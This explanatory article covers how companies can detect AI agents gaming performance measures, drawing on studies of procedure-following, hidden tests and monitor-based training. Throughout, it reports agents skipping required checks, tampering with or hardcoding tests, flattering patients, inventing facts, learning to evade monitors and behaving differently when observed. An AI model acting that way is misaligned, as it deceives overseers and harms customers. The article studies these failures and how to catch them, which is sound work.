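A company can score how an agent reached its answer as well as whether the answer was right. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested four language models this way on business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods and sorting customer complaints. Each task had a correct answer and a set of tools the agent was supposed to use. The paper counted a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of those tools.

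When the models received the whole procedure in their instructions, between 2.1% and 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, ended in a correct answer without the required steps. On a task about vetting business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came without any of the required checks.

A correct answer is not enough, because the checks exist for unusual cases. If 90% of the firms that apply for a bank account are legitimate, an agent that approves every application is right 90% of the time but misses every illegitimate firm, which are the ones the bank wanted to find.

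The second score also made an improvement look smaller. When Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures in stricter language, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, rose by 21.8 points, from 61% to 83%. The share of runs that both followed the procedure and reached the correct answer rose by only 17.8 points. Nearly a fifth of the accuracy gain therefore came from runs that did not follow the procedure.

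Schabert and Peters then had a server release the steps one at a time. Correct answers without the required steps fell to between 0.2% and 0.3% of runs. The drop is partly automatic, because the server withholds each step until the agent reports completing the previous one. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of accuracy, perhaps because they could no longer look ahead or correct an earlier mistake. The smallest model gained 6.5 points on the stricter score.

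The procedure score records which tools the agent called but not whether it used the results, so an agent rewarded for calling tools could call them all and ignore what they returned. Results also depend on the threshold. When Schabert and Peters required agents to call every expected tool instead of half, two of the four models followed the procedure slightly less often with step-by-step delivery than without it.

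The procedure can also be wrong. Schabert and Peters excluded one warehouse task because a faulty barcode tool made an agent that followed the procedure give the wrong answer in 41% of cases. A company that scored only the procedure would have passed those runs. Scoring the answer as well protects against this, because a wrong answer from an agent that followed the steps is a reason to inspect the steps.

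### Tests that the agent never sees

Programmers can check for gaming by giving the agent one set of tests and keeping another set hidden. An agent that solves the problem should pass both, but one that changes the visible tests, or writes their expected answers into its code, will usually fail the hidden ones.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on programming problems. The model could see some of the tests, and in some runs it could edit them. Twelve hidden tests per problem showed whether its program really worked. About a fifth of the runs contained an attempted shortcut, according to labels mostly from an LLM judge.

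Hidden tests are good at exposing crude shortcuts but much worse at exposing rare faults. A program that gives wrong answers for half of all inputs has about a one in 4,000 chance of passing 12 randomly chosen tests, while a program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 54% chance. Jiang and colleagues also found 150 runs in which the agent took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests.

A gap between visible and hidden results also shows only the shortcuts that succeed. If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, it fails both sets and the attempt leaves no gap, though a later attempt may work. This matters when a company uses the gap to train a monitor. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, Jiang and colleagues compared pairs of runs, one with an attempted shortcut and one without. Monitors trained only on successful shortcuts gave the attempt the higher score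 between 13% and 65% of the time, depending on the monitor (chance would be 50%). Monitors trained on all attempts did so at least 96% of the time.

The method needs a version of the goal that is hidden from the agent and easy to check. This is available more often in software than in customer service. The company could mix a few test conversations in with the real ones, with staff posing as customers whose problems have known solutions. But if the agent can recognize the staff, it can behave well only with them.

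### Training against a monitor

So far, the second measure has only been used to observe the agent. A developer may be tempted to also lower the agent's reward whenever a monitor detects gaming. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They built three training environments, each with a loophole. In one, a small model wrote code and could tamper with the tests. In another, it answered medical questions and could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken guess. In the third, it wrote biographies and could earn a higher score by inventing facts. They ran every condition ten times.

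Experiments in the coding environment tested two realistic monitors, an LLM judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal states). Most runs still ended in reward hacking because the models learned to evade the monitors.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that had access to the correct verdict but gave the wrong one at random. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or beat realistic monitors whose accuracy, measured before training, was equal or higher. A monitor's accuracy on a fixed test was therefore a poor guide to how well it worked during training.

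Suppose the customer-service agent misleads customers in ten equally common ways. One monitor always catches nine of them and always misses the tenth. Another catches each of the ten 70% of the time, at random. The first monitor catches more at the start, 90% of cases. But if training removes the nine ways that lead to penalties, only the tenth remains, and the first monitor catches none of it. The second monitor still catches 70% of cases, whichever ways the agent uses, so no way of misleading customers reliably avoids detection.

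A company can't buy the simulated monitor, because building it required knowing the right answer in every case. The practical lesson is to look at how a monitor's mistakes are distributed as well as how many it makes.

The obvious precaution is to check the agent with a judge that took no part in training. Wong and colleagues did this in three of the runs, using three other LLM judges. The accuracy of the judge used in training had dropped by 43%, and that of the other three dropped by between 30% and 34%. The estimates are imprecise, and stronger or better-instructed judges might have done better. Still, a measure kept out of training can fail if its mistakes resemble those of the measure used in training.

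Other results were more encouraging. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, though all four judges had performed about equally well beforehand. Easier problems also helped. Without any monitor, every run on the hard coding problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones, probably because the model could earn more reward on easy problems without hacking. Similarly, a company that demands an impossible share of closed conversations makes gaming more attractive. When Wong and colleagues combined a stronger judge with easier problems and a lower threshold for penalties, the judge suppressed the medical and biography hacks almost completely.

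When Jiang and colleagues used a monitor to penalize cheating throughout training, the share of passing programs that relied on cheating fell from between 82% and 91% to between 1% and 5%, and the monitor remained accurate. Their monitor was trained on many thousands of labeled runs from the same coding environment, while the realistic monitors that Wong and colleagues tried first were trained elsewhere or given only general instructions. This may explain much of the difference in results. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples from their own coding environment, it also suppressed the hack, although in new runs the model still showed signs of learning to evade it. Such a monitor is useful against a known shortcut, but a company can't collect thousands of examples of a shortcut it hasn't discovered.

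### Rotation, reserved measures and random audits

A company that expects gaming can change its measures from time to time, keep some out of training, or audit conversations at random. Each has drawbacks, and none works in every case.

Rotating the measures makes it harder for people to prepare for any one of them. But a training process responds to the average reward over many weeks, so rotating four measures is much like using all four at a quarter of the weight. If a shortcut earns the agent one point, and the only measure that reveals it applies a quarter of the time, the penalty must exceed four points to outweigh the gain on average. Wong and colleagues found that heavier penalties suppressed hacking better but also gave the model more incentive to learn evasion. Rotation can also ruin a control chart, which needs 20 to 30 weeks of baseline data. The company can avoid this by recording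 every measure every week and rotating only which ones affect decisions.

Keeping a measure out of training keeps it useful as a warning, but the agent is then not directly corrected for the harm the measure detects. The measure should also differ in kind from those used in training. If an LLM judge scores the agent during training, a second LLM judge is a weak check because it may have the same errors, while phone calls to customers or payment records are likely to have different ones.

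Even a reserved measure becomes less reliable if the company uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a version that games the target has a one in five chance of passing the check by luck. If the team tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. The company can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts, recording them all, and testing the chosen version again on new customers. Tuning the agent until it passes would also turn the measure from a warning into a constraint that the agent is optimized to meet.

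Medicare recently took a step in this direction when CMS (2026), the agency that runs it, adopted a measure of excess days in acute care for a program that cuts payments to hospitals for failing to report their data, not for poor results. Measures of this type include time in emergency departments and under observation, which the readmission penalties don't count. Hospitals still have a reason to game the new measure, because they want to protect their reputations, but the financial reward for doing so is much smaller. CMS has also added readmissions after sepsis to the penalty program, with an extra year before they affect payment, according to the AHA, the hospitals' trade association.

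Random audits can find gaming that the routine figures miss. If the company checks 25 of its 500 weekly conversations (5%), at ten minutes each, the work takes about four hours a week. If 4% of all conversations contain a false assurance, each weekly sample has a 64% chance of including at least one.

Audits can also deter people, who behave differently when they know somebody may check. If an AI agent never learns the results of an audit, the audit can detect gaming but not deter it. If the company feeds the results back into training, it needs large penalties. With 5% of conversations audited and 80% of the gaming in them detected, the penalty has to be more than 25 times the gain from the shortcut. Feeding the results back also makes the auditor part of the reward, and the agent may learn what the auditor tends to miss.

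Choosing conversations at random doesn't make the auditor's mistakes random. An auditor who always believes plausible explanations will do so however carefully the company draws the sample. The company can make the errors closer to random by also choosing the audit method at random for each conversation, such as calling the customer, searching the payment records, or having an expert review it. A shortcut that would pass one check may then face a different one. This costs more than using a single method, because staff have to be ready to use all three.

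Wong, Jiang, Schabert and their colleagues ran their studies in training environments and benchmarks, where they knew the right answers. None of the teams followed a deployed agent for months to see whether rotation, reserved measures or random audits kept working. Wong and colleagues also warn that larger models may show more sophisticated behavior than the small one they trained.

All three are less likely to catch gaming by an agent that can tell what the company measures. Drawing the audit sample after the conversations are over keeps the agent from knowing which ones staff will read, but the agent could still know what they will look for. It might issue refunds correctly because they leave a payment record, and be careless with spoken advice, which leaves no record of whether it worked.

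The company could test for this by telling its own agent, in the instructions for a random half of conversations, that the company counts customers who return within seven days. Staff would call a sample of customers from both halves to ask whether their problems were solved. If the informed agent has fewer returning customers but just as many unsolved problems, it is improving the measure without improving the service. Detecting a fall in returns from 8% to 6% would take about 2,550 conversations in each half, or ten weeks, and the phone survey would need to be large enough to detect a similar difference. A capable agent might also work out what the company counts without being told. It would then behave the same way in both halves, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that knowing the measure makes no difference.
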